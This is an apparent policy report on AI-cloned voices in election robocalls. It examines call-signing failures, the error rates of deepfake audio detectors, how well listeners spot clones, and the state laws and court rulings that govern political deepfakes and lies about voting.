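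Nobody seems to have tested how often human review catches deceptive messages. Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting have had to listen to every recording since their May 2025 settlement with the League of Women Voters, but they don't publish how many campaigns they reject. A client can avoid review by using a broadcaster that doesn't listen, or by leasing equipment and sending the calls directly. A client could also write a message that a reviewer would take for ordinary campaigning. An unfamiliar voice giving a plausible but wrong polling place would be harder to catch than a cloned president's voice, because the reviewer would have to look up the address.

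### A-level signatures on illegal calls

Once the broadcaster has sent the calls, voters depend on phone companies to sign them honestly.

Many do not. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a May 2026 proposal to tighten call signing, gathers several measurements:

- Numeracle, which sells caller identity services, found that 48 percent of illegal calls carried an A-level signature.
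- The American Bankers Association analyzed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A- or B-level signature.
- Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call analytics company, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Some of the largest carriers had given A-level signatures to about 8 percent of these calls. Other carriers had given them to 57 percent.

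The TNS figures are the most convincing because no caller can have a right to an invalid number, so every one of those A-level signatures was wrong. Numeracle's figure is harder to interpret because an illegal call can come from a number the caller has a right to use, in which case the A-level signature is correct. The bankers' figure combines A-level and B-level signatures. A provider that signs a call at B level does not vouch for the caller's right to the number, so those signatures may have been accurate.

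A call's signature level gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, reports data from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. It classed 1.6 percent of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8 percent of B-level and 7.8 percent of C-level calls. But A-level calls were so numerous that, on these figures, they still accounted for roughly two in five signed robocalls.

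The ten phone companies with the highest proportion of robocalls may be improving. In August 2026, 71 percent of their signed calls carried an A attestation, down from 89.4 percent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The ten companies can change from month to month, which may explain some of the fall.

### Could better signing have exposed Kramer's number?

The FCC blames much of the bad signing on a "knowledge gap". One company often assigns a customer's phone number while another puts the customer's calls onto the network, and the second company has no direct way to know whether the customer may use the number. Lingo was in this position, because Kathy Sullivan's mobile service came from US Cellular.

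The May 2026 proposal would write into the rules the FCC's decision in Lingo's case that a customer's general promise is not enough for an A. The originating company could give an A if it had assigned the number itself, or if the customer had a delegate certificate, a cryptographic credential from the company that assigned the number. US Cellular would have had no reason to give Kramer or Life Corp. a certificate for Sullivan's number, so Kramer's calls could not properly have received an A.

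Kramer's calls would still have gone through, probably with a B-level attestation. TransNexus' August data suggest that about 96 percent of B-level calls are not robocalls, so few phone companies would block a call just for having a B. Kramer could also have legitimately received an A by renting a New Hampshire number.

Tracking the companies behind illegal calls is more promising against mass fraud than against election robocalls. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers account for 80 percent of the illegal calls it analyzed, few enough to cut off or supervise closely. But an election caller who needs only one evening can use a different carrier.

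### Signatures that disappear along the way

A call can also lose a correct signature before it reaches the voter. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-protocol networks, and an older segment anywhere on the route strips out the signature, as Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that when the FCC asked how well the system works, eight commenters raised the older segments and five raised improper A-level signatures.

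The loss of signatures mostly affects smaller companies. TNS (2025) reports that 84 percent of calls between seven of the largest US carriers were signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21 percent of other traffic. A voter with a small rural phone company is therefore much less likely to benefit from call signing than one with Verizon.

The overall share of calls arriving with a signature rose from 38.0 percent in September 2025 to 54.8 percent in August 2026, the highest TransNexus has recorded. In 2025 the FCC proposed giving phone companies two years to upgrade their older networks or adopt another way to pass on the signature information. It is also worried that some companies deliberately send calls through old equipment to remove the signature, which an upgrade deadline would make harder.

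### Automatic detectors on phone audio

Detection software looks for traces that speech generators leave in audio. It gives each clip a score and labels the clip fake if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but flags more genuine speech. Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common. At that threshold, a detector with a 10 percent rate misses a tenth of the fakes and wrongly flags a tenth of the real clips.

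Phone lines make detection harder because they compress speech with software called a codec, which removes detail that the detector may rely on. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a simple detector on 36 measurements of each clip, then tested it on speech under seven codec conditions. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5 to 23.5 percent when the compression differed from that in its training data. The error rate of a version that used only four measurements, all describing the lowest resonance of the voice, rose less, from 17.0 to 22.9 percent, but that version was hardly more accurate on unfamiliar compression.

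These detectors are deliberately simple, and Sukhdeve and colleagues present theirs as a possible complement to more accurate neural networks. More powerful detectors also have weaknesses. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds that their performance falls moderately under conventional codecs such as MP3 and much more under neural codecs, which use AI to rebuild speech from a compact code. The most fragile systems had learned to treat traces of neural codecs as a sign of fakery, but genuine speech sent through such a codec would carry the same traces. Ordinary phone calls still mostly use conventional codecs, so this problem is more relevant to future networks.

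New generators are another problem for detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. The study scored each detector by how often it ranked a fake as more suspicious than a genuine clip, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Audio detectors' scores were 48 percent lower than on older test sets, a drop large enough to make an almost perfect detector little better than guessing. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

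### A million calls and 3,000 fakes

Suppose a detector screens a million political calls in the week before an election, and 3,000 of them carry a cloned voice. Even if it catches most of the fakes, it also checks 997,000 genuine calls, and a small error rate on such a large number produces many false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is:

fakes caught ÷ (fakes caught + genuine calls flagged)

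The first two rows use the error rates that Sukhdeve and colleagues measured. The other two describe hypothetical detectors that are much better.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% errors, familiar compression | 2,715 | 285 | 94,715 | 2.8% |
| 23.5% errors, unfamiliar compression | 2,295 | 705 | 234,295 | 1.0% |
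| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 2,970 | 30 | 9,970 | 23% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2,970 | 30 | 997 | 75% |

At the error rates in the second row, a phone company that blocked every flagged call would block about 100 genuine calls for every fake one. A detector that catches 99 percent of fakes must flag fewer than about three in a thousand genuine calls for most of its flags to be correct.

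Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that a call is unlawful, because campaigns may use AI voices with recipients' consent. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) covers a request from Club for Growth that, if granted, would increase the number of such calls and make an alarm even weaker evidence of a violation. The detector also wouldn't flag a lie told in a human voice, which is what voters heard in most of the cases before 2024.

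The calculation is very different for recordings than for calls. A robocall campaign plays the same message to everyone, so the detector will probably flag nearly all of the 3,000 fake calls or nearly none. If each campaign makes 3,000 calls, the million calls contain about 333 recordings, one of them fake. The weaker detector would flag about 78 genuine recordings and have almost a one-in-four chance of missing the fake.

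One person could listen to all 333 recordings in about five and a half hours, spending a minute on each, so checking them at the broadcaster is far more practical than screening calls on the network. Software could help the broadcaster, for example by picking out recordings that need a longer listen. A detector should also work better on the client's original file, which the broadcaster has, than on a call compressed by the phone line.

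### What listeners can hear

If no company stops the call, the voter has to recognize the fake. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played real and artificial speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who recognized the fakes 73 percent of the time. Giving people examples beforehand helped only slightly.

Voice generators have since improved. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), participants judged that a cloned voice and a real one belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time. They recognized AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance.

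Voters on the phone have a harder task than these participants, who knew that some of the voices were fake and could concentrate on spotting them. Phone compression also hides some of the flaws that reveal a clone. But voters have information that a laboratory clip leaves out. They may find it odd that a president is telling them not to vote, or know that he isn't on the ballot. Many New Hampshire recipients probably became suspicious because of the call's content rather than its sound. A fake message from a local official about a changed polling place would give them less reason for suspicion.

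### What would have stopped the New Hampshire call

Review by the broadcaster is the control most likely to have stopped the message, if the reviewer had a duty to refuse messages like it. A court order now imposes that duty on Voice Broadcasting.

Blocking Biden's voice at ElevenLabs would have delayed Carpenter, possibly by only a few minutes. Accurate call signing might have added a warning on some phones. Voters' phone companies could not have detected the cloned voice reliably, and would have needed software to listen to the calls as they came in. Each measure might have reduced the number of voters who heard the message, but none was likely to stop the robocalls.

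The New Hampshire call was also unusually easy to catch. The case for review is weaker when a caller uses a voice people don't recognize, words the message carefully and looks for a careless broadcaster.

### What the controls cost everyone else

The most direct harm is that some lawful calls don't get through. Judging by TransNexus' figures, if phone companies blocked every C-level call, they would stop about 12 other calls for each robocall. Convo, which provides video relay service, told the FCC that calls from its Deaf users may receive C-level signatures and be blocked or marked as spam. Blocking is especially harmful just before an election, because a campaign can't usefully resend a blocked reminder after the vote.

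Checks on customers raise privacy problems. The FCC has proposed that phone companies collect at least a name, physical address, government ID number and alternate phone number from new and renewing customers. Bode (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, reports that 16 groups oppose the plan, and argues that it would undermine anonymous prepaid phones and help government surveillance. Collecting ID might have made the Guelph caller, who used a prepaid phone, easier to find. It would not have helped against Kramer, who gave his broadcaster his own name. Collecting data on millions of prepaid customers would be a large loss of privacy for the sake of catching a few deceptive callers.

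Screening live calls would be even more intrusive, because phone companies would have to analyze the audio of private conversations as well as robocalls. A broadcaster can review a recording without listening to private conversations, because the client has already supplied the message to be played to thousands of strangers.

The burden on small firms varies by control. According to National Law Review, the FCC's May 2026 proposal would replace flexible expectations with detailed rules, and providers would have to document checks on every phone company that sends them traffic. They would have to collect each company's bank details, copies of its leaders' government ID, and the names of anyone who owns 10 percent or more of it. A large carrier can hire staff for this, but a firm with two employees may have to give up some customers or close. The FCC believes the work is manageable because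 each provider deals directly with only a few of the roughly 10,900 companies in the FCC's database.

Consent checks also exclude some people who have good reasons to use cloning services. Someone who has lost their speech to illness may want to rebuild their voice from old recordings but can't read a consent statement aloud.

Listening to recordings takes little time by comparison, about a minute per campaign, although checking an address or phoning a candidate's office takes longer. The greater risk is that nervous reviewers will refuse legitimate messages. A broadcaster earns little from any single client and could be sued over one bad message, so it has an incentive to turn away harsh but honest attacks, parodies, and warnings about real problems at the polls. A candidate with a large budget can take a refused recording to another company, but a volunteer group with one evening left before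 the vote may not have time.

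## Rules that apply before the vote, and what courts have allowed

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a voice broadcaster does not violate it by refusing a recording, but a state that bans the same recording has to defend the ban in court. Many states have passed such bans or milder versions, and judges have blocked several.

### What state laws require

By autumn 2026, about 31 states regulated political deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that make real people appear to say or do things they did not. At least 28 of them required some form of disclosure, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). Token Runner also counted 31, using a tracker kept by the advocacy group Public Citizen and excluding a Hawaii law that a judge struck down and a Massachusetts law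 that expired.

Of these laws, only Louisiana's mentions phone calls, according to Token Runner. Since August 1, 2026, anyone who places an AI call there in a public figure's voice must disclose the use of AI at the start. Tennessee and Vermont require a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end of AI audio, but it is unclear whether those rules cover calls.

The table shows the main kinds of law and where the best-documented examples stood in early December 2026.

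| Kind of law | Example | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive deepfakes | Minnesota, 2023 | Makes it a crime to spread a realistic fake of someone before an election, without their consent, to hurt a candidate or influence the result | In force, with two challenges pending |
| | California, AB 2839 | Bans deceptive AI content in election messages in the 120 days before a vote | Struck down in August 2025, appeal pending |
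| | Hawaii, Act 191 | Bans "materially deceptive" media that could harm a candidate or change voting behavior | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Disclosure | Montana, SB 25 | Requires a label on deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before voting starts | Federal judge ruled for a political committee in September 2026 |
| | Louisiana, Act 559 | Requires a disclosure at the start of AI calls in a public figure's voice | In force, no known challenge |
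| Takedown duty | California, AB 2655 | Requires large online platforms to act on reports of deceptive election content | Blocked, appeal pending |
| Ban on lies about voting | Minnesota election law | Bans knowingly false information meant to stop people voting, and lets courts forbid it in advance | Appeals court ruled for one group in August 2026 |

Minnesota's deepfake law would fit a case like Steve Kramer's better than New Hampshire's impersonation law did. It covers sound recordings and doesn't require the person imitated to be a candidate, so Joe Biden's absence from the ballot would not have mattered. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that Kramer meant to influence the election result, which he denied.

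Someone who wants voters to believe a fake will leave out any disclosure the law requires, so disclosure laws help before a vote only if another company, such as the broadcaster, refuses to send a recording without one. Otherwise they give prosecutors a simpler offense to prove afterward. In Maryland, the consultant Julius Henson's only conviction was based on the missing line about who had paid for the call.

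### Who has faced complaints

The complaints that drew attention in 2026 concerned advertisements, mailers and social media posts. Walker describes three from the campaign season:

- In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against the incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI-generated ads showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state bans such ads within 30 days of an election, and Goodwin argued that the period should be counted back from the start of early voting. The campaign removed the ads and called them "obvious parody".
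- In Wisconsin, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for Congress, sent her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a warning letter on September 30. He had posted a video in which an AI version of Cooke said she wanted to take advantage of corruption. He replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist".
- In North Carolina, Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to her opponent, state senator Michael Lee, in August, although the state has no law against AI in campaign ads.

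In Montana, three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator about mailers from a committee run by Dan Bartel, a former legislator. Two of them, state lawmakers running in Republican primaries, said the mailers showed them waving a pride flag and wearing a button with pronouns, according to Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. The day before a court hearing on the AI law, the regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Bartel's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

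No fine or conviction from these disputes appears to be public, and none involved a phone call or a lie about how to vote. So far, candidates have mostly used or threatened to use the laws against opponents who mocked them. That may be partly because no known caller has repeated what Kramer did.

### False portrayals of candidates

The first big test of these laws began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock advertisement. In it, an AI copy of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 that September. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing.

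Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, a month before the presidential election. On August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California), he ruled for Kohls and other plaintiffs, including the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Kohls's lawyers summarize his reasons in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. Mendez found that the law discriminated between viewpoints, so it had to pass strict scrutiny. That test requires a law restricting speech to serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. He concluded that California had chosen censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies. He also objected that the law let people sue over videos that had not harmed them.

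California argued that the law required only a label. Mendez replied that a compulsory label would "kill the joke". Kohls's lawyers say the required disclaimer was too large to fit on his videos. The law was also too vague, because the state could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

A spoken disclosure on a recording is a lighter burden than a label that covers a video. In 2024, Mendez left in place AB 2839's requirement for a spoken disclosure on audio-only messages, the part of the law most relevant to robocalls. In 2025 he struck it down along with the rest of the law because he found that no part could stand alone.

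According to Kohls's lawyers, the judge ruled that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, the takedown law. Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The ruling matters little for robocalls, because a call reaches the voter directly and leaves no post to remove. California appealed in September 2025. Both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, but no appeals court decision has come to light.

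Hawaii lost next, in January, when Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Act 191. She found that it restricted political speech according to its content and its speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that Judge Susan Watters ruled for Bartel's committee in Montana in September 2026. The Montana ruling is the most worrying for states because SB 25 is a disclosure law, which courts usually treat more leniently than a ban. "It just requires disclosure," said its sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*.

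Minnesota's deepfake law has survived so far, but for reasons unrelated to free speech. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's version of the Harris video. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against both in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on a law blog, reprints much of the opinion. Kohls could not sue because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he labels his as parodies. Franson could sue because her post had no label, but she had voted for the law and then waited 16 months to ask for an emergency order against it.

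Musk's company X has challenged the same law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino did not let X use Section 230 because she found no evidence that it spreads deepfakes with the intent the law requires. No court has decided in either case whether the ban itself is constitutional.

### Lies about when, where and who can vote

A false portrayal of a candidate is usually part of an argument that opponents can answer, while a false election date adds nothing to any argument. The Supreme Court recognized the difference in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places. In a footnote, the justices said they did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Michigan Supreme Court drew a similar line when it narrowed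 the law used against Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl.

That line is now less secure. On August 20, 2026, the Eighth Circuit ruled on a Minnesota law that forbids transmitting information within 60 days of an election if the sender knows it is materially false and intends it to stop someone from voting. Almost any legislature trying to outlaw deceptive robocalls would use similar words.

The plaintiff was again the Minnesota Voters Alliance, which had won *Mansky*. It says people convicted of felonies can't vote until they finish their whole sentence, including supervised release. Minnesota law lets them vote once they leave prison, but the group believes the state constitution does not. One county sued the group for damages and an order to stop it from saying that people on supervised release can't vote.

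Judge David Stras, writing for a three-judge panel in the Eighth Circuit's *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), sided with the group. His reasoning went as follows:

1. A statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The Supreme Court held this in 2012, when it overturned the conviction of a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor.
2. The *Mansky* footnote allows states to ban some misleading messages about voting, but only by means that the First Amendment permits.
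3. Fraud is unprotected because a victim relies on the lie and suffers for it. Minnesota's law required no such victim, and there is no long tradition of punishing lies about voting.
4. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and it failed. The state has contact details for everyone on supervised release and could simply tell them their rights. The law also let private opponents sue, and it punished statements that eligible people could not vote but not statements that ineligible people could.

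The ruling is preliminary and protects only the Alliance and its members. Much of it also depends on unusual facts. The Alliance was arguing about what a constitution means, while a robocall giving the wrong election date involves no such dispute. Minnesota also knew exactly whom to correct, but after a robocall only the caller and a few companies have the list of numbers called.

Other parts of the reasoning would also apply to robocalls. In the seven states the Eighth Circuit covers, a prosecutor would now have to satisfy strict scrutiny even for a deliberate lie about polling hours, and a defendant could repeat the objections to private lawsuits and one-sided coverage. Requiring proof that a voter relied on the lie would bring a law closer to a fraud law but make cases much harder to win. For example, every recipient who testified against Kramer had realized that they could still vote.

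States could probably improve such laws' chances in court by limiting them to facts that officials set, such as dates, hours and addresses, and by letting only public prosecutors enforce them. Laws that narrow would not cover Burkman and Wohl's warnings about police databases, and perhaps not Kramer's advice to "save your vote".

### Orders that stop a message in advance

Minnesota's law also let a court "prevent or restrain" a violation if there was a reasonable basis to believe someone intended one. The Eighth Circuit called this a prior restraint, a government order forbidding speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. The judges objected to the low standard of proof and the lack of a time limit. They noted that, with only 60 days available, an official could get an order and then wait until the election was over.

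An order like this would rarely stop the first wave of robocalls, because officials usually learn of a call when voters' phones ring, but it could stop a second wave. Burkman and Wohl's later calls went out almost three weeks after the first, which left time for a court to act. A judge would also have had a recording by then, instead of having to guess what the callers might say.

The robocall orders that courts have already issued are much harder to challenge than a statute forcing every broadcaster to reject "intimidating" messages would be. The injunction against Kramer followed a judgment that he had broken the law, and Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting agreed to the screening they must now do. Under such a statute, the state would decide which messages to block, and nobody would have consented.

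### Federal rules on how people call

Rules that apply to a call regardless of its message avoid many of these problems. The Ninth Circuit upheld the penalty against Scott Rhodes because it punished his use of false numbers and the harm they caused, not his opinions. In 2020, the American Association of Political Consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the TCPA's requirement of consent for robocalls to mobile phones. The Court found that Congress had unfairly favored calls collecting government debts, but it removed that exception and kept the consent requirement for political calls.

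In the summer of 2024 the FCC proposed two further rules. One would have required callers to disclose their use of AI when they asked for consent and again during each AI-generated call. The other would have required television and radio stations to ask whether political advertisements contained AI-generated content and, if so, to tell their audiences. Neither appears to have become final. Brendan Carr, who opposed the advertising rule as a commissioner, became chairman in January 2025.

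The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) objected to the rule on calls, arguing that the cost of complying and of defending against accusations would in effect ban AI for poorly funded campaigns. It also gave the hypothetical example of a campaign using AI to make get-out-the-vote calls in its own candidate's voice, with the candidate's consent. The campaign would have to attach a warning to an honest message that it could have produced without AI. This is a fair criticism of a rule that covers every use of AI, but it is weaker against a rule like Louisiana's, which applies only when the voice belongs to a public figure.

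A disclosure rule might have made some difference in New Hampshire, because Voice Broadcasting's staff noticed the missing opt-out sentence and might also have noticed a missing AI disclosure and asked about the voice.

In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, also declined to start a rulemaking. Public Citizen had asked it to state that deliberately deceptive AI advertisements violate an existing ban on candidates fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for their opponents. The FEC instead issued an interpretation saying that the ban applies whatever technology is used. The ban covers candidates and their agents, so it probably would not have covered Kramer, who said he acted without the Phillips campaign's knowledge.

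### What McLaughlin changed

Even the FCC's existing reading of the law on AI voices has less force than it had in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute over unwanted faxes. The FCC had concluded that the TCPA did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts had treated that reading as binding. The justices held, by six votes to three, that trial judges in private lawsuits must interpret the statute themselves, and that they must respect the agency's view but are not bound by it.

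A judge could therefore reject the FCC's February 2024 ruling that a cloned voice is "artificial". That would make little difference to a call like Kramer's, which would still count as "prerecorded", but it could matter for AI programs that talk with voters in real time. A judge might still find such a program's voice artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, but callers can no longer be certain of that.

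*McLaughlin* could matter more for broadcasters. Before the decision, Judge Steven McAuliffe relied partly on FCC guidance when he refused to dismiss the New Hampshire voters' claims against Life Corp. and Voice Broadcasting, and the two companies settled soon afterward. A broadcaster facing similar claims today could ask the judge to disregard that guidance.

### Club for Growth's request

The FCC can also loosen its rules. In August 2026, Club for Growth asked it to let all noncommercial political callers use artificial voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. Under the proposal, according to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), callers could ring the same line no more than three times in 30 days, would have to offer an automated way to opt out, and could not make calls that cost the recipient money.

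These are largely the conditions that already apply to landlines, where political robocalls generally need no consent, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, was cautious in welcoming the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices because of that gap. He wrote in *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem* that the TCPA applies to election calls only "in limited measure".

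Club for Growth says that AI calls would help groups reach more voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, notes that the FCC already exempts some calls to mobile phones about package deliveries and bank accounts, and argues that the Constitution protects political conversation "at least as highly as a delivery update". The argument has some force, because the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. But people usually expect a delivery, and few expect calls from every group with an interest in an election. The limit of three calls also applies to each caller separately, so a voter in a close race could hear from dozens of groups.

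Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, told the Associated Press that the change would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that it could weaken a major deterrent. He has a point, because the FCC's $5.1 million fine against Burkman and Wohl depended entirely on calls to mobile phones without consent. Under Club for Growth's proposal, the FCC could no longer fine a caller on that ground if the caller met the other conditions. State laws against voter suppression and the federal law against spoofing would still apply.

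Comments closed on October 19, 15 days before the midterms. That day Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged the FCC to refuse the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026), and the agency said it had no plans to act. Token Runner found no order in the FCC's records as of October 28, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued one since. The FCC has not rejected the request, so it could still grant it before the 2028 election.

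The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) also asked for comments on Joe Shields's request that the agency treat a texting system as an autodialer if a person's only role is to click "send" thousands of times an hour. If the FCC agreed, many campaigns would need consent for their mass texts, though people who lie about polling places would probably ignore that requirement too.

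### Too late or too broad

The timing of past cases supports early intervention. Investigators learned Kramer's name two weeks after the January primary, and a fine in September could not restore any votes that people had missed. Even the New York court's order to correct Burkman and Wohl's message came nine weeks after their first calls. Harper calls the last days of a campaign "a period where harm has outsized impact". *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), from the digital rights group EPIC, supported California's defense of AB 2839 in court.

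Free-speech groups reply that governments already have the laws they need and that broad new ones will punish honest speakers. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling against California. Much of the record supports these groups. Every penalty against Kramer, Burkman and Wohl came from a law that predates cloned voices, while the new laws have mainly produced complaints about parodies and mailers. An accusation shortly before an election can also silence a campaign, even if a court later rejects the accusation.

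The claim that existing laws are enough is weaker for protecting the election at hand, because those laws punished these callers long after people had voted. Free-speech advocates, and the judges who agree with them, usually answer that the remedy for a lie is a true reply. That works for a public video, which anyone can see and rebut, but a robocall reaches a private list of people, and few such calls will be answered as quickly as the one in New Hampshire was.

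A state could make such replies easier by requiring broadcasters to hand over the list of numbers within hours of a credible complaint, so that election officials could send a correction to the same people. The judge in the New York case attempted something similar when he ordered Burkman and Wohl to call everyone back. Such a rule should face fewer First Amendment objections than a ban because it would add speech, but sharing voters' phone numbers would raise privacy concerns. Officials would also need to identify the broadcaster holding the list faster than investigators traced the calls in New Hampshire.
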